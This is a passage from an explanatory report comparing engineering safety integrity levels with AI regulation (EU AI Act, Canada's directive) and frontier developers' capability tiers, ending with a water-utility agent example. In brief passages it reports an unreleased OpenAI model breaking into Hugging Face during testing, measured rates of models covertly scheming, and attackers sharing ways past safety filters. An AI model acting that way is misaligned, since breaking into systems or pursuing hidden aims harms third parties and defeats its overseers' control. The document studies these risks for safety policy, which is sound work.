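The checker's task can still be somewhat easier. A lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, can detect a solid object in the car's path without recognising it as a person. A checker that braked for every such object would catch many missed pedestrians. It would also brake for cardboard boxes, and it could not tell that a child on the pavement was about to run into the road. If engineers made it less sensitive, it would miss more people. Braking is not always safe either. Klüver and colleagues note that stopping all movement is usually safe for a factory machine but may not be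 for a car on the road.

Suppose the network misses 1 pedestrian in 10,000 and the lidar checker misses 1 in 100. If their failures are independent, both miss the same pedestrian 1 time in a million, which is the target for the driverless car. The carmaker would need only 30,000 failure-free trials for the network and 300 for the checker. But thick fog could cause both to fail. If 5% of the network's misses happened in conditions where the checker always failed too, the car would miss about 6 pedestrians in a million.

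Proving independence by testing takes as many trials as testing the whole system. To show that the checker catches 99% of the pedestrians the network misses, engineers need about 300 of those misses. The network misses one pedestrian in every 10,000 encounters, so collecting 300 misses would take 3 million encounters, the same number needed to test the two components together. The split reduces testing only if engineers have other grounds for expecting the components to fail in different situations, such as sensors that work on different physical principles.

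Those grounds no longer hold if the components share too much. Klüver and colleagues explain that a second channel does not protect the system from faults in a shared input, and that identical channels tend to have the same design faults. ISO/IEC suggests using different development teams, training data, labelling rules and sensors.

### Whether levels prove that software is reliable

The trouble with neural networks has revived an old criticism that applies to assurance levels for any software. Critics object that a level mostly prescribes development methods, and that nobody has established how much each method reduces the failure rate. Software developed to a high level could therefore fail more often than software developed to a lower one, and nobody could tell from the level alone.

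Ellims and Monkhouse (2012), in *Agonising Over ASILS*, argue from their work on an in-wheel electric motor that the emphasis on ratings is misplaced and may be counterproductive. MCAS partly supports this view. Its main faults were in Boeing's requirements for the software, so more careful programming would not have fixed them. But a higher classification would have ruled out its reliance on a single sensor, so the level did matter to the design.

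The best defence of these levels is that testing cannot replace them. Nobody can test a system for 3 billion hours before selling it, so some of the evidence has to come from how people built it. Reviews and structured tests find faults, even if nobody can convert the results into a probability of failure, and the levels direct the most expensive work to the functions that could kill someone. Coding errors have rarely caused accidents in aircraft and railway signalling, where engineers have long worked this way. That record is encouraging, but we cannot tell how much of it is due to these methods and how much to simple designs, experienced staff and redundant equipment.

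The defence is weaker for a neural network, because it has no comparable record and nobody wrote its behaviour line by line. But engineers can measure how often a network misses a pedestrian, while developers of ordinary braking software seldom have to produce such a figure. At ASIL B, 30,000 representative trials without a failure may give a carmaker better direct evidence of reliability than exists for many conventional programs. At ASIL D, the driverless car in the example needs 3 million such trials, and its maker has to start counting again each time it retrains the network.

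## Public law: the EU's high-risk class and Canada's impact levels

An engineer using IEC 61508 or ISO 26262 would probably give no assurance level to a system that ranks applications for unemployment benefit, because a wrong ranking does not injure anyone directly, though it can leave a family without income for months. The European Union's AI Act and a Canadian directive for federal departments both cover such systems. The AI Act puts them in a single class, called high-risk, while the directive assigns each system one of four impact levels.

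### Two routes into the high-risk class

The AI Act bans a few uses of AI, imposes heavy duties on high-risk systems and leaves most other systems with few duties or none. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe two routes into the high-risk class.

The first route is through product law. An AI system is high-risk under this route if it meets two conditions. It must be a product covered by certain EU laws, such as those on lifts, toys and medical devices, or a safety component of such a product. The product must also require a third-party conformity assessment, which is a check by an outside body before sale. This route relies on lawmakers' earlier grading of products, since product laws generally require outside checks for complex or dangerous products.

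The second route is a list of uses in the Act's Annex III. They fall into eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. Only the specific uses listed count. A system enters the class if its provider (the company or body that puts it on the market) intends it for one of them.

A system's intended purpose includes what the provider writes in manuals and advertising. A provider that markets a general-purpose system for almost any task cannot keep it out of the high-risk class just by excluding high-risk uses in its terms of service. This is stricter than IMDRF's medical scheme, in which one sentence in the manufacturer's description can change the category.

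The European Commission published the draft guidelines on 19 May 2026. Secure Privacy, a compliance software vendor, reports that the consultation ran until 23 July and that the final version is due by the end of the year. The guidelines will not be binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since July, amends the Act to delay the high-risk duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for listed uses, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for products. Lawmakers delayed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. A system already on the market when the duties start to apply is exempt until its design changes significantly, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

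Most of the high-risk requirements do not apply directly to some products, including aircraft and, since the Omnibus, machinery. EU bodies instead write these requirements into the sector's own rules.

### What makes a component a safety component

A component qualifies if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property, as with a camera system that stops a robot when someone comes near. It also qualifies if its failure endangers people or property, whatever its purpose.

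The second test resembles the start of a hazard analysis. In an example from the European Commission, an AI system makes a household gas boiler burn more efficiently. The system is a safety component if its failure could produce carbon monoxide, even though its purpose is to save fuel rather than to protect anyone. A system that only schedules the heating around the household's habits is not a safety component, because the worst result of its failure is a cold house or a high bill. Failure includes incorrect or misleading outputs as well as loss of function.

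The AI Act's test has only two outcomes, yes or no, unlike a hazard analysis. Under the Act, a lift door that bruises a passenger and lane assistance that steers a car into oncoming traffic are both safety components, although an analyst using ISO 26262 would distinguish between them.

The Omnibus added two paragraphs that matter for advisory functions. The European Parliament and Council wanted to stop the old definition from covering more systems than the risk justified. AI used solely for non-safety aspects of user assistance, optimisation or convenience is not a safety component. But AI whose failure would endanger health and safety is one, even if that exclusion would otherwise apply. A provider therefore could not keep a control-room advisor out of the high-risk class by calling it "user assistance" if wrong advice could endanger someone.

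### Water, power and road traffic

Annex III lists AI used as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The European Commission's draft guidelines are narrower here than the Act's definition, because they would include a system only if it performs a safety function that directly protects the infrastructure's physical integrity. That excludes systems that merely inform, support or optimise. The guidelines seem to drop the Act's test of what happens if the system fails.

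An AI system that saves electricity by adjusting the pumps in a water network could burst a main and flood a street if it failed. It appears to be a safety component under the Act's definition because its failure would endanger people, but the draft guidelines class it as an optimiser and leave it outside the high-risk class. The Commission's reading has some support in the Act's preamble, which describes safety components as systems that directly protect infrastructure or people. But the Omnibus later repeated the failure test in the body of the Act, and the final guidelines should take account of that.

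The draft's examples are also hard to reconcile. An AI pressure sensor in a drinking-water network is high-risk, as is a translation tool that helps staff in a transport control centre talk to drivers. A robot that patrols a heating plant is outside the class because it can only detect problems, not act on them. But the translation tool cannot act either, and detecting dangerous situations is the first safety function on the Commission's list.

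The classification of some examples depends on other safeguards. An AI system that predicts when a gas pipeline needs maintenance is outside the high-risk class because the existing safety systems work independently of it. More generally, the Commission would take into account whether a backup could prevent the harm. This is the legal equivalent of giving credit for a protection layer, but without the failure probability or detailed test of independence that a process engineer would use. Less maintenance can place more demands on the safety systems that are supposed to prevent the harm, as with the nuclear plant's maintenance advisor.

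The class also depends on who runs the infrastructure, because the Commission reads the Act as covering only operators that a member state has formally identified as critical. The same pressure sensor could therefore be high-risk at one water company and not at another. The operator's status may roughly indicate how many people a failure would affect, but it is a poor guide to how badly each person would be affected. The electricity category leaves out safety components in nuclear energy production, which other EU law and treaties govern.

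### The exemption for minor roles in a decision

Article 6(3) lets a provider take a system out of the high-risk class, even though its use is on the list, if the system meets any one of four conditions. The examples below come from the European Commission, some slightly simplified.

| Condition | Meets it | Does not meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow procedural task | sorting school applications by the grade applied for | labelling documents "useful" or "less useful" |
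| Improving finished human work | pointing out contradictions in a finished report | replacing a plan with a substantially different one |
| Detecting patterns in past decisions | finding inconsistencies in a teacher's grading | inferring criteria from past decisions and proposing a new one |
| Preparatory task | finding the legal rules relevant to an application | recommending how to decide it |

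The exemption resembles engineers' practice of assigning lower assurance levels to advisory functions. It is granted on the grounds that a system in an exempt role does not materially influence the outcome of the decision. A system that recommends an outcome does not qualify, even if an official is free to reject the recommendation. Under the draft guidelines, a provider cannot avoid the high-risk class simply by requiring human involvement. Human involvement counts only as evidence that the AI's task is narrow or preparatory.

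This is close to the FDA's idea of model influence. It is more cautious than Braband and Schäbe's rule for assistance systems, and the medical experiments support that caution.

The provider decides whether the exemption applies. It must write down its reasons before putting the system on the market, and register the system in an EU database. The Omnibus shortened the registration form but kept the duty to register, which the European Parliament and Council call crucial for public accountability. National authorities can ask for the provider's assessment, reclassify the system and fine a provider that misclassified it to avoid the rules. But nobody has to approve the exemption in advance, and the provider has a financial interest in claiming it.

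The provider only has to meet one of the conditions. It does not have to show separately that the remaining risk is small, although the Commission accepts that some risk may remain. An engineer would find this strange, because a narrow task can still have serious consequences if it goes wrong.

In one of the draft's examples, an AI system summarises medical reports for an official who decides on healthcare benefits. The system can be exempt because the official must review the relevant information in the reports before deciding. Suppose it summarises 10,000 reports and leaves out a decisive fact in 1 of every 100. If officials go back to the original report only half the time, they decide 50 cases without that fact. The summaries look complete, so officials have no reason to check those cases in particular. An engineer would want to know how often officials read the reports before counting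 their review as a safeguard, but the exemption doesn't require anyone to measure this.

Under the Act, a listed system that profiles people cannot use the exemption and is always high-risk. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as health, finances, reliability or performance at work. Software that looks for inconsistencies in past hiring decisions could meet the third condition, but it loses the exemption if it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics. Sorting people by age or height is not necessarily profiling, because it may not involve any judgement about them.

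Providers also cannot avoid the high-risk class by dividing a system into small parts. If several AI components together influence a decision about someone, the Commission treats them as one system, and a component that would be exempt by itself loses its exemption. The same rule applies to AI agents that work together through linked actions. ISO 26262, by contrast, allows lower assurance levels for components that are independent of each other.

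### Canada's questionnaire

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making took effect in April 2019. The Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that oversees federal administration, issued it as a binding policy for departments. It is not an act of parliament and does not bind private companies, provinces or cities. It covers technology that either assists or replaces an official's judgement, so it can apply even when an official makes the final decision.

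Before using such a system, a department completes the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, an online questionnaire, and publishes the results. Some questions add points for risk, based on the project, the algorithm, the data, the kind of decision, how long its effects last and how easily they can be reversed. Others give points for mitigation, such as consulting experts, testing for bias, protecting privacy and giving people a way to challenge a decision.

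The risk score, as a percentage of the maximum, determines one of four levels.

| Level | Effects of the decision | Score | Who may make the final decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | little or no impact, reversible and brief | 0–25% | the system |
| II | moderate impact, probably reversible and short-term | 26–50% | the system |
| III | high impact, hard to reverse and ongoing | 51–75% | a person |
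| IV | very high impact, irreversible and perpetual | 76–100% | a person |

Canada sets a system's impact level by its possible effects, including those on people's rights, dignity, privacy, health and economic interests, and on ecosystems. Duties increase with the level. From level II, outside experts must review the system. At higher levels, people affected by a decision get fuller explanations and staff get more training. A level III system needs approval from the department's most senior official, and a level IV system needs approval from the Treasury Board.

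A department that earns at least 80% of the available mitigation points may deduct 15% from its risk score:

final score = 0.85 × risk score.

Canada's assessment deducts 15% of a system's risk score only if its mitigation score is at least 80%. The deduction can lower the system by one level at most, and only if its risk score is not far above the boundary. For example, a system with a risk score of 55% moves from level III to level II because the deduction lowers its score to 46.75%. A system with a score of 65% stays at level III because its score only falls to about 55%.

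The deduction resembles the credit engineers give for other safeguards, but it has a weaker basis. A process engineer who claims a tenfold risk reduction for a relief valve must support that number with evidence about the valve. The Canadian department gets the same 15% whether its measures prevent nearly all errors or almost none. Some measures, such as consulting experts during design, may be valuable without preventing any particular error.

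The deduction can also remove a safeguard by lowering a system from level III, where a person must make the final decision, to level II, where this is not required. Good documentation and consultation can therefore help a department qualify to operate without an official who might have caught a mistake. The rule would be safer if the deduction could not remove the requirement for a human decision.

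Another weakness of adding up points is that low scores on other questions can offset a high score for permanent harm. In the Canadian score, which combines answers to dozens of questions, this can happen when the project is small, the data are simple and the algorithm is easy to explain. An analyst in a chemical plant instead starts from the worst credible outcome. ISO 26262's shortcut also adds numbers, but it uses only three, one of which is the severity of the harm.

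### One ranking system under both laws

Suppose an unemployment agency gets 1,000 applications a month but can decide only 600. An AI system uses each applicant's savings, household and work history to predict how urgently they need the money, then ranks the applications by urgency. Officials decide every case themselves, starting at the top of the list, and the applications they don't reach that month have to wait.

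The human review works well for applications near the top, because the official can see from the file if the system has exaggerated someone's need. But suppose the system has wrongly placed 20 people who are about to run out of money among the bottom 400. The officials could review the first 600 applications perfectly without helping any of them. If they also checked 40 applications chosen at random from the bottom 400, they would find about two of the 20, which would reveal the problem but leave most of those people waiting. For this failure, an engineer should give almost no credit for human review, even though a person makes every decision.

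In the EU, the system is high-risk. Annex III covers AI that public authorities use to evaluate people's eligibility for essential benefits or to grant, reduce or withdraw them. The European Commission includes systems that prioritise applications when resources are limited, because they influence when people get a benefit and whether they can get it in practice. One of its examples is a system for unemployment support. The provider cannot use the exemption from the high-risk class, because ranking goes beyond a narrow procedural task and predicting need from personal circumstances is profiling.

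If the system only translated the applications or sent each one to the right office, it would be exempt or outside the listed use. It would still be high-risk if it flagged possible fraud for an official to investigate, because a flag can delay or stop a payment.

In Canada, the directive applies because the system helps officials make decisions about individuals. The level depends on the full questionnaire, so the 55% score used here is only an illustration. That score would put the system at level III, or at level II with the mitigation deduction.

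| | EU | Canada |
|---|---|---|
| Result | high-risk | level III, or II after the deduction |
| Why the system is covered | benefits are a listed use | it assists an administrative decision |
| Effect of the official's final decision | none | does not exempt the system, though partial automation can score lower |
| Who classifies it | the provider, subject to inspection | the department, which publishes the result |
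| Outside check before use | none required | expert review |
| Target for the error rate | none | none |

The EU does not require an outside assessment of the system because, among the listed uses, only biometric systems can need one. The provider must manage risks, control the quality of its data, document the system and design it so that people can oversee it. The agency must also assess the system's effects on fundamental rights before using it. If the system was in use before December 2027 and its design does not change significantly, it need not comply until August 2030.

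If the Canadian agency reaches level II, it faces less demanding rules and could let the system reject the lowest-ranked applications without involving an official. It would first have to redo the questionnaire, and full automation should raise the score. If the score still stayed at or below 50%, the directive would not require a person to make the decision. In the EU, the system would remain in the same class, and the law would still require effective human oversight.

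### One class without a target

The EU's approach differs from engineering practice in two ways. Whether a system enters the high-risk class by this route depends on whether its use is listed, regardless of how severe its failures might be. Every system in the class also faces the same requirements. Sovrano and Masetti compared the Act's 2021 draft with IEC 61508 and described the draft's way of assigning risk categories as qualitative and the standard's as quantitative.

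According to the European Commission, using a list keeps the rules targeted, spares most AI systems an unnecessary burden and has the same effect in every member state. A provider can check the list without estimating the probability of an accident, and cannot use an optimistic estimate to avoid the high-risk class. The specialists' disagreement over the driverless pod shows how much such estimates can vary.

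The list also lets the law cover harms that engineers leave out when they rate systems only by the injuries they could cause. In the Netherlands, the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, partly with the help of an algorithm that selected applications for checking, and many of the parents fell into debt.

But a fixed list will always leave something out. Under the draft guidelines, tax relief does not count as an essential benefit, although losing it can hurt a family as much as losing a payment of the same size. The Commission can add uses to the list and must review it every year, but people may already have been harmed by the time it acts. A general test based on consequences, like the second half of the safety-component definition, would cover new uses from the start, but providers would be less certain whether the law applied to them.

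The lack of grades within the EU's high-risk class is harder to defend. A provider must identify its system's risks and reduce them to an acceptable level, so a more dangerous system should get more work. But the provider largely decides how much more, whereas an assurance level would set a minimum. Canada's directive shows that a government can grade harms to rights by how lasting and reversible they are, without estimating how often they will happen. Its scoring rule is crude, but its four descriptions of impact are a reasonable starting point for grading the EU's class.

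Neither law sets a numerical target. The AI Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy and leaves much of the detail to technical standards, whose late arrival was one reason for the Omnibus. A single number would make little sense for a class that includes both lift doors and benefit applications, but a target for one kind of system would be practical. For the ranking system, the agency could require that fewer than 1 in 100 low-ranked applicants urgently need the money. Under the 3/*p* rule, finding no urgent case in a random sample of 300 low-ranked applications would be evidence that the system meets this target.

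Deciding what counts as urgent would be harder. Engineers can usually agree that a pedestrian was in the road, but two honest officials may disagree about whether a family with three weeks' savings should go ahead of one with two weeks' savings and a working relative. The agency would have to settle such questions before it could measure the system's errors. It should settle them in any case, because a model trained on past decisions will otherwise reproduce the officials' answers.

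## Frontier models: tiers set by capability

The EU and Canadian rules for public systems start from an AI system's purpose. Developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, cannot easily do the same, because one customer may use a model to write e-mails and another to analyse satellite images. They sort models by what they can do, and plan stronger safeguards once a model could cause a disaster or help someone cause one. Lawmakers use cruder thresholds, based mainly on training computation and the developer's revenue.

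### What triggers a tier and what follows

OpenAI tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The second version of its *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, covers severe harm, meaning the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, OpenAI tracks a capability only if its risk is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with existing tools, and either immediate or impossible to remedy.

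OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* sets two capability thresholds. A model has High capability if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical capability if it could create unprecedented ones. OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before it releases a High model, and for a Critical model it also needs them during development, when the model could already do damage.

In August 2026, OpenAI reported early signs that a coming model, Astra, might reach the Critical level for cybersecurity (*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*). Two weeks later, it confirmed in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model at that level. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after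 the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company is rewriting the framework because it no longer fits the systems OpenAI is building.

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. In the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, they cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and the acceleration or automation of AI research. The company runs early-warning tests so that it can prepare before a model reaches a level. Once a model reaches one, the company aims to meet a recommended security standard for protecting it from theft, and releases it only if a governance body accepts a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable.

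Anthropic has changed its scheme the most. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, describes how the original 2023 policy matched capability levels with required safeguards, known as AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put the safeguards in place before reaching the next level. It rewrote the policy in February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4*, in effect since July 2026, uses the term ASL only for the protections on existing models, because the company found fixed lists of future controls too rigid. The policy now has four thresholds.

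| Threshold | What triggers it | What Anthropic plans to do |
|---|---|---|
| Known types of chemical or biological weapon | the model significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use one | keep its ASL-3 protections, such as filters, access controls and security measures |
| Novel chemical or biological weapons | the model can replace scarce experts, of whom there may be only hundreds | apply protections at least as strong to more uses, and advise policymakers |
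| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | people rely heavily on a system that has wide access and some ability to act covertly | publish its assessment of the system's abilities, behaviour and risk |
| Automated research | models could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at competitive cost, or AI doubles the pace of AI progress | improve security, keep full development logs and get outside review of its risk reports |

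Anthropic plans to do these things whatever its competitors do. It also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but does not commit to following them alone. It argues that if one careful developer paused, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. A chemical company could not argue this way, because closing its plant removes that plant's risk even if rival plants stay open. The argument is somewhat persuasive for weapons advice, which a criminal might get from another company's model, but much less so for sabotage by Anthropic's own systems, which the company can prevent by not running them.

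The threshold for automated research has been the hardest to apply. Suppose better algorithms and more computing normally make models' effective scale grow ninefold in a year. Doubling the pace would produce two years' growth in one, or 81-fold. In November 2026, Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on the models it expected to build and the speed of its progress, not on its current models. A day earlier, the company had judged, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model did not meet it, as Zinner notes in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026). The evaluation nonprofit METR had already found it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had crossed the early-warning threshold, though it agreed that their catastrophic risk was low (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

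Meeting this threshold requires Anthropic to delay development only if it has a clear lead and cannot make a strong safety argument, or if all its competitors at this level can make one and its own safeguards are weaker. Otherwise, a pause is its own choice. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company paused the general release of new advanced models on 30 November so that safety measures could keep up.

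### Thresholds in law

The EU, California and New York all count the arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model.

| Law | Who is covered | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models with systemic risk | providers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations | evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, protect the model from theft |
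| California's SB 53 | developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with extra duties above $500 million in annual revenue | publish a report on each new model and report critical incidents within 15 days; larger developers also publish a safety framework |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations that have over $500 million in annual revenue | publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 72 hours |

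The EU's threshold creates only a presumption of systemic risk. A provider can argue that its model poses no such risk, and the European Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk even if it used less computation.

A developer can estimate training computation before it has a model to test, and poor testing cannot lower the figure. But the figure becomes a poorer guide to capability as algorithms improve. If the computation needed for the same result fell by two-thirds each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take about 4 × 10²⁴ in three years, well under all three thresholds. Revenue is an even poorer guide to danger, because it mainly indicates whether a company can afford to comply. A company with revenue of $400 million could train a model as dangerous as a larger company's.

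The American laws also let developers define the capability tiers, whereas engineers cannot write their own definition of SIL 3. California requires a large developer to describe its thresholds but does not specify where to set them. According to GovAI, company frameworks served as a foundation for all three laws.

### How far the comparison with SILs holds

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) call the developers' tiers a "potential analogue" of safety integrity levels. The two are similar in that they link stricter safeguards to greater potential harm. For known weapons, for example, Anthropic recommends that developers guard against opportunistic theft of a model, while for novel weapons it recommends security that even well-funded attackers would be unlikely to defeat.

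Feakins and colleagues also point out that SILs usually rest on industry standards, while the developers' tiers rest on voluntary commitments. They suggest writing equivalent standards for particular hazards, although they acknowledge long-standing reservations about SILs.

A larger difference is that a SIL applies to a function, whereas a capability tier applies to a model. Astra is Critical whether it drafts an e-mail or runs a pump, and a model below every threshold stays below them even when a water company lets it open valves. Anthropic's threshold for misaligned AI is a partial exception, because it depends on how much people rely on a system and what the system can access. The automated research threshold is a different kind of exception, because Anthropic met it based on models it had not yet built.

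A higher SIL requires a function to fail less often, whereas a higher capability tier means that a model can do more. A higher-tier model may therefore run the pump better than a weaker one. A water company that chose a low-tier model because it seemed safer could end up with more wrong commands.

Having a user check the output also doesn't reduce the safeguards that a capability tier requires, and it shouldn't, because the user may be the attacker. Anthropic exempts some trusted users from its filters, but it chooses them for who they are rather than how well they catch errors.

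Finally, the tiers have no target failure rate. Anthropic (2026) says its risk reports "quantify risk", but the headings in its August *Risk Report* (2026) grade risk in phrases such as "somewhat unlikely" and "very unlikely". Feakins and colleagues do cite numbers for scheming, in which a model covertly pursues its own aims. Work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, reduced it from over 10% to under 1%. A tenfold reduction spans one SIL band, but no tier specifies whether 1% is low enough.

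Someone could set a target for the safeguards. Suppose that 500 people a year ask a model to help them build a biological weapon, and that 1 in 1,000 would succeed with its full help. Without filters, there would be an attack every two years. If society would tolerate one attack every 10,000 years, the filters could fail on at most 1 request in 5,000, which is in the SIL 3 band. To demonstrate that rate by the 3/*p* rule, testers would need 15,000 independent attempts without a failure.

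But a filter, unlike a relief valve, faces attackers who look for the methods that the testers missed, so the test would not resemble real use for long. Someone who gets past a filter can repeat the method and share it, so the failure rate could rise from 1 in 5,000 to nearly 1 in 1 within a day. The target would still be useful as a minimum, since filters that failed the test would certainly be too weak.

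### Khlaaf's case for starting with the context

Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer, argued for a different starting point several months before Anthropic published its first tiers. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) takes its central idea from automated driving, where engineers define an operational design domain, the conditions in which a system is supposed to work. A car that is safe on a motorway in clear weather may not be safe in a city or in snow, so nobody can assess its risk without knowing the conditions it will drive in.

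Khlaaf thinks general-purpose models need the same treatment, because they have too many possible applications for a general safety assessment to be tractable. She points out that aviation regulators certify a particular design against particular requirements and have no assessment for a "generic" vehicle. She would therefore require a separate risk assessment for each intended use. Even when several uses share a hazard, its causes and consequences may differ from one use to another.

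The assessor first chooses an application, such as health care, and then considers the users, the parts of the system that could fail, the groups it might treat differently, and the assets at risk. For each combination, the assessor lists the hazards, rates their severity and likelihood, adds safeguards, and rates the hazards again. In one of Khlaaf's examples, the training data for a skin cancer classifier include too few people with darker skin, so the classifier may miss their cancers. She rates the severity as critical and the likelihood as probable. A general test of whether a model can recognise skin cancer could easily overlook this hazard.

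She also asks what role any human in the loop actually has. Someone could earn human credit by correcting errors, but not by being there only to take responsibility.

Khlaaf does not claim that existing assurance levels would then work for AI. She explains that engineers cannot quantify the failures of learned models the way they quantify failures of control equipment, and that many methods for building confidence in software do not carry over. A model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns. She leaves estimating likelihoods to future research, so a hospital could use her method to identify which hazards to examine, but not yet to determine how reliable the classifier is.

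### Why a list of uses is not enough

Khlaaf's method works best when a company gives a model a definite job. A general chatbot's only declared function is to answer whatever people ask, so its operational design domain would exclude very little. Its developer still has to decide whether to release it and cannot wait for thousands of customers to finish their own assessments.

Those assessments could also miss the danger even if they were all correct. Suppose that the 500 would-be attackers are spread evenly over 10,000 businesses that use the model, among them a bank and a tutoring service. Each business can expect one attacker every 20 years and, without filters, one successful attack every 20,000 years. That is within the tolerance of one in 10,000 years, so no business has a reason to add filters. Together, however, the businesses would contribute to an attack every two years, which someone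 could see only by assessing the model's use across all of them.

Khlaaf partly anticipates misuse by treating a security threat as a kind of hazard. But an attacker can use the tutoring service to plan a weapon, and the tutoring company is unlikely to list weapons design among the service's intended uses. A thief who steals the model can use it without involving any business.

Autonomous harm can also arise without anyone choosing the use that causes it. Constantin reports that during testing, one of OpenAI's unreleased models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said OpenAI had underestimated what the model could do. An analyst who classified the model's function beforehand might have described it as "solve test problems" and listed a wrong answer as the worst outcome. A good hazard analysis would have included a break-in only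 if the analyst had known the model was capable of one.

Using severity alone would not solve the problem. Feakins and colleagues observe that if a model had even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the severity would seem to be infinite. Every function of that model, even drafting e-mails, would then need the highest level, and the levels would no longer separate dangerous functions from harmless ones. British safety law requires companies to reduce extreme risks as far as is reasonably practicable. A capability tier lets a developer do this once for the whole model, by protecting it from theft and limiting what it will help with.

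Developers are also the only ones who can take some of these measures. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that whether someone can use a model for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on the safeguards its developers put in place. As Anthropic's chief executive, he has an interest in how governments regulate developers, but the point is sound. A water company can limit what a model does to its pumps, but it cannot stop a criminal from using the same model elsewhere.

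### Different questions about the same model

Capability tiers and assurance levels are compatible because they inform different decisions. A tier helps a developer decide how well to guard a model and whether to release it, but it is almost useless to a water company deciding how reliable its pump control has to be.

Some developers and lawmakers already use both approaches. The EU has a high-risk class for listed uses and a computation threshold for models. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) clarifies the requirements for high-risk uses in areas such as health and finance, and adds controls for when Claude takes physical actions autonomously. Such rules depend on use, as an assurance level does, but they do not specify how often a function may fail.

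Confusing a model's capability tier with the assurance level of its function would be dangerous. A model in a low tier may still be unsafe to run a pump, and a developer still has reason to protect a model that a customer promises to use only for e-mail.

The two assessments overlap in one respect, because a model's capabilities affect the worst credible outcome of a function. If an e-mail assistant uses a model that can break into well-protected systems, and the assistant has access to the company's network, the analyst has to consider a break-in as well as a badly written e-mail. If the assistant can only write text for an employee to read and send, a break-in is much less likely. The company can therefore lower the assurance level by removing the network access, while the model stays in the same tier.

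## A general-purpose agent with tools at a water utility

An AI agent can have dozens of tools, some harmless and some dangerous, so an analyst has to decide whether to grade the agent as a whole or each thing it can do. The agent and the numbers in this example are invented.

A utility takes water from a river and supplies 50,000 people. Its agent, which runs on a general-purpose language model, reads sensor logs, answers operators' questions, files work orders and changes the chlorine setpoint, the concentration that the dosing controller is set to maintain. The agent adjusts the setpoint ten times a day to save chlorine.

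Too much chlorine in drinking water can make people ill, but underdosing is more dangerous because it can let deadly bacteria survive. In May 2000, bacteria from farm manure got into a well in Walkerton, Ontario, and the chlorine dose was too low to destroy them. Seven people died and about 2,300 fell ill. The staff had routinely entered false chlorine readings in the log, so an agent that relied on it would not have detected the problem.

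In the hypothetical plant, treated water spends six hours in a tank before it reaches anyone. A separate chlorine analyser that the agent cannot read triggers an alarm in a regional control centre from the tank's outlet. A duty engineer there, who does not use the agent, can close the outlet.

### A level for each action

The utility will tolerate an outbreak caused by any one of the agent's functions no more than once in 100,000 years. Under IEC 61508, this limit gives the following levels.

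| Action | Worst credible outcome | Reversible | Time to harm | Independent detection | Human credit | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read sensor logs | leak of data that helps an attacker | no | weeks or more | access records | none | none |
| Answer a question | operator sets too low a dose, causing an outbreak | the dose, not the illness | 6 hours | hand test and separate alarm | 10 × 10 | SIL 2 |
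| File a work order | technician disconnects the alarm for a week | yes, once someone notices | none unless the dose is also wrong | lost signal at the control centre | none | none |
| Change the setpoint | dose too low, causing an outbreak | the dose, not the illness | 6 hours | separate alarm | 10 | SIL 3 |

The duty engineer has hours to correct a dangerous setpoint and an instrument that does not depend on the agent, which justifies the usual tenfold credit. The agent may then make at most one dangerous change in 10,000 years, or about 1.1 per 100 million hours, which is in the SIL 3 band. Without the credit, the function would need SIL 4. Both levels rest on the pessimistic assumption that the river is always dirty enough to cause an outbreak.

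An answer from the agent can cause the same outbreak if it leads an operator to lower the dose. The medical experiments give little reason to credit the operator for reading the answer critically. But suppose the plant requires operators to test a water sample by hand an hour after any change they make, and this test catches nine out of ten dangerous doses. With the duty engineer as a second check, the agent can be allowed one dangerous answer per 1,000 years, which is SIL 2. A company that allows only one human credit would require SIL 3.

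A work order that wrongly disconnects the alarm causes harm only if someone or something also sets a dangerous dose. If the setpoint function meets its own target, the agent could make this mistake five times a year, for a week each time, and stay within the utility's tolerance. This calculation treats the two mistakes as independent, although the same agent could make both.

### Removing the setpoint tool or limiting its range

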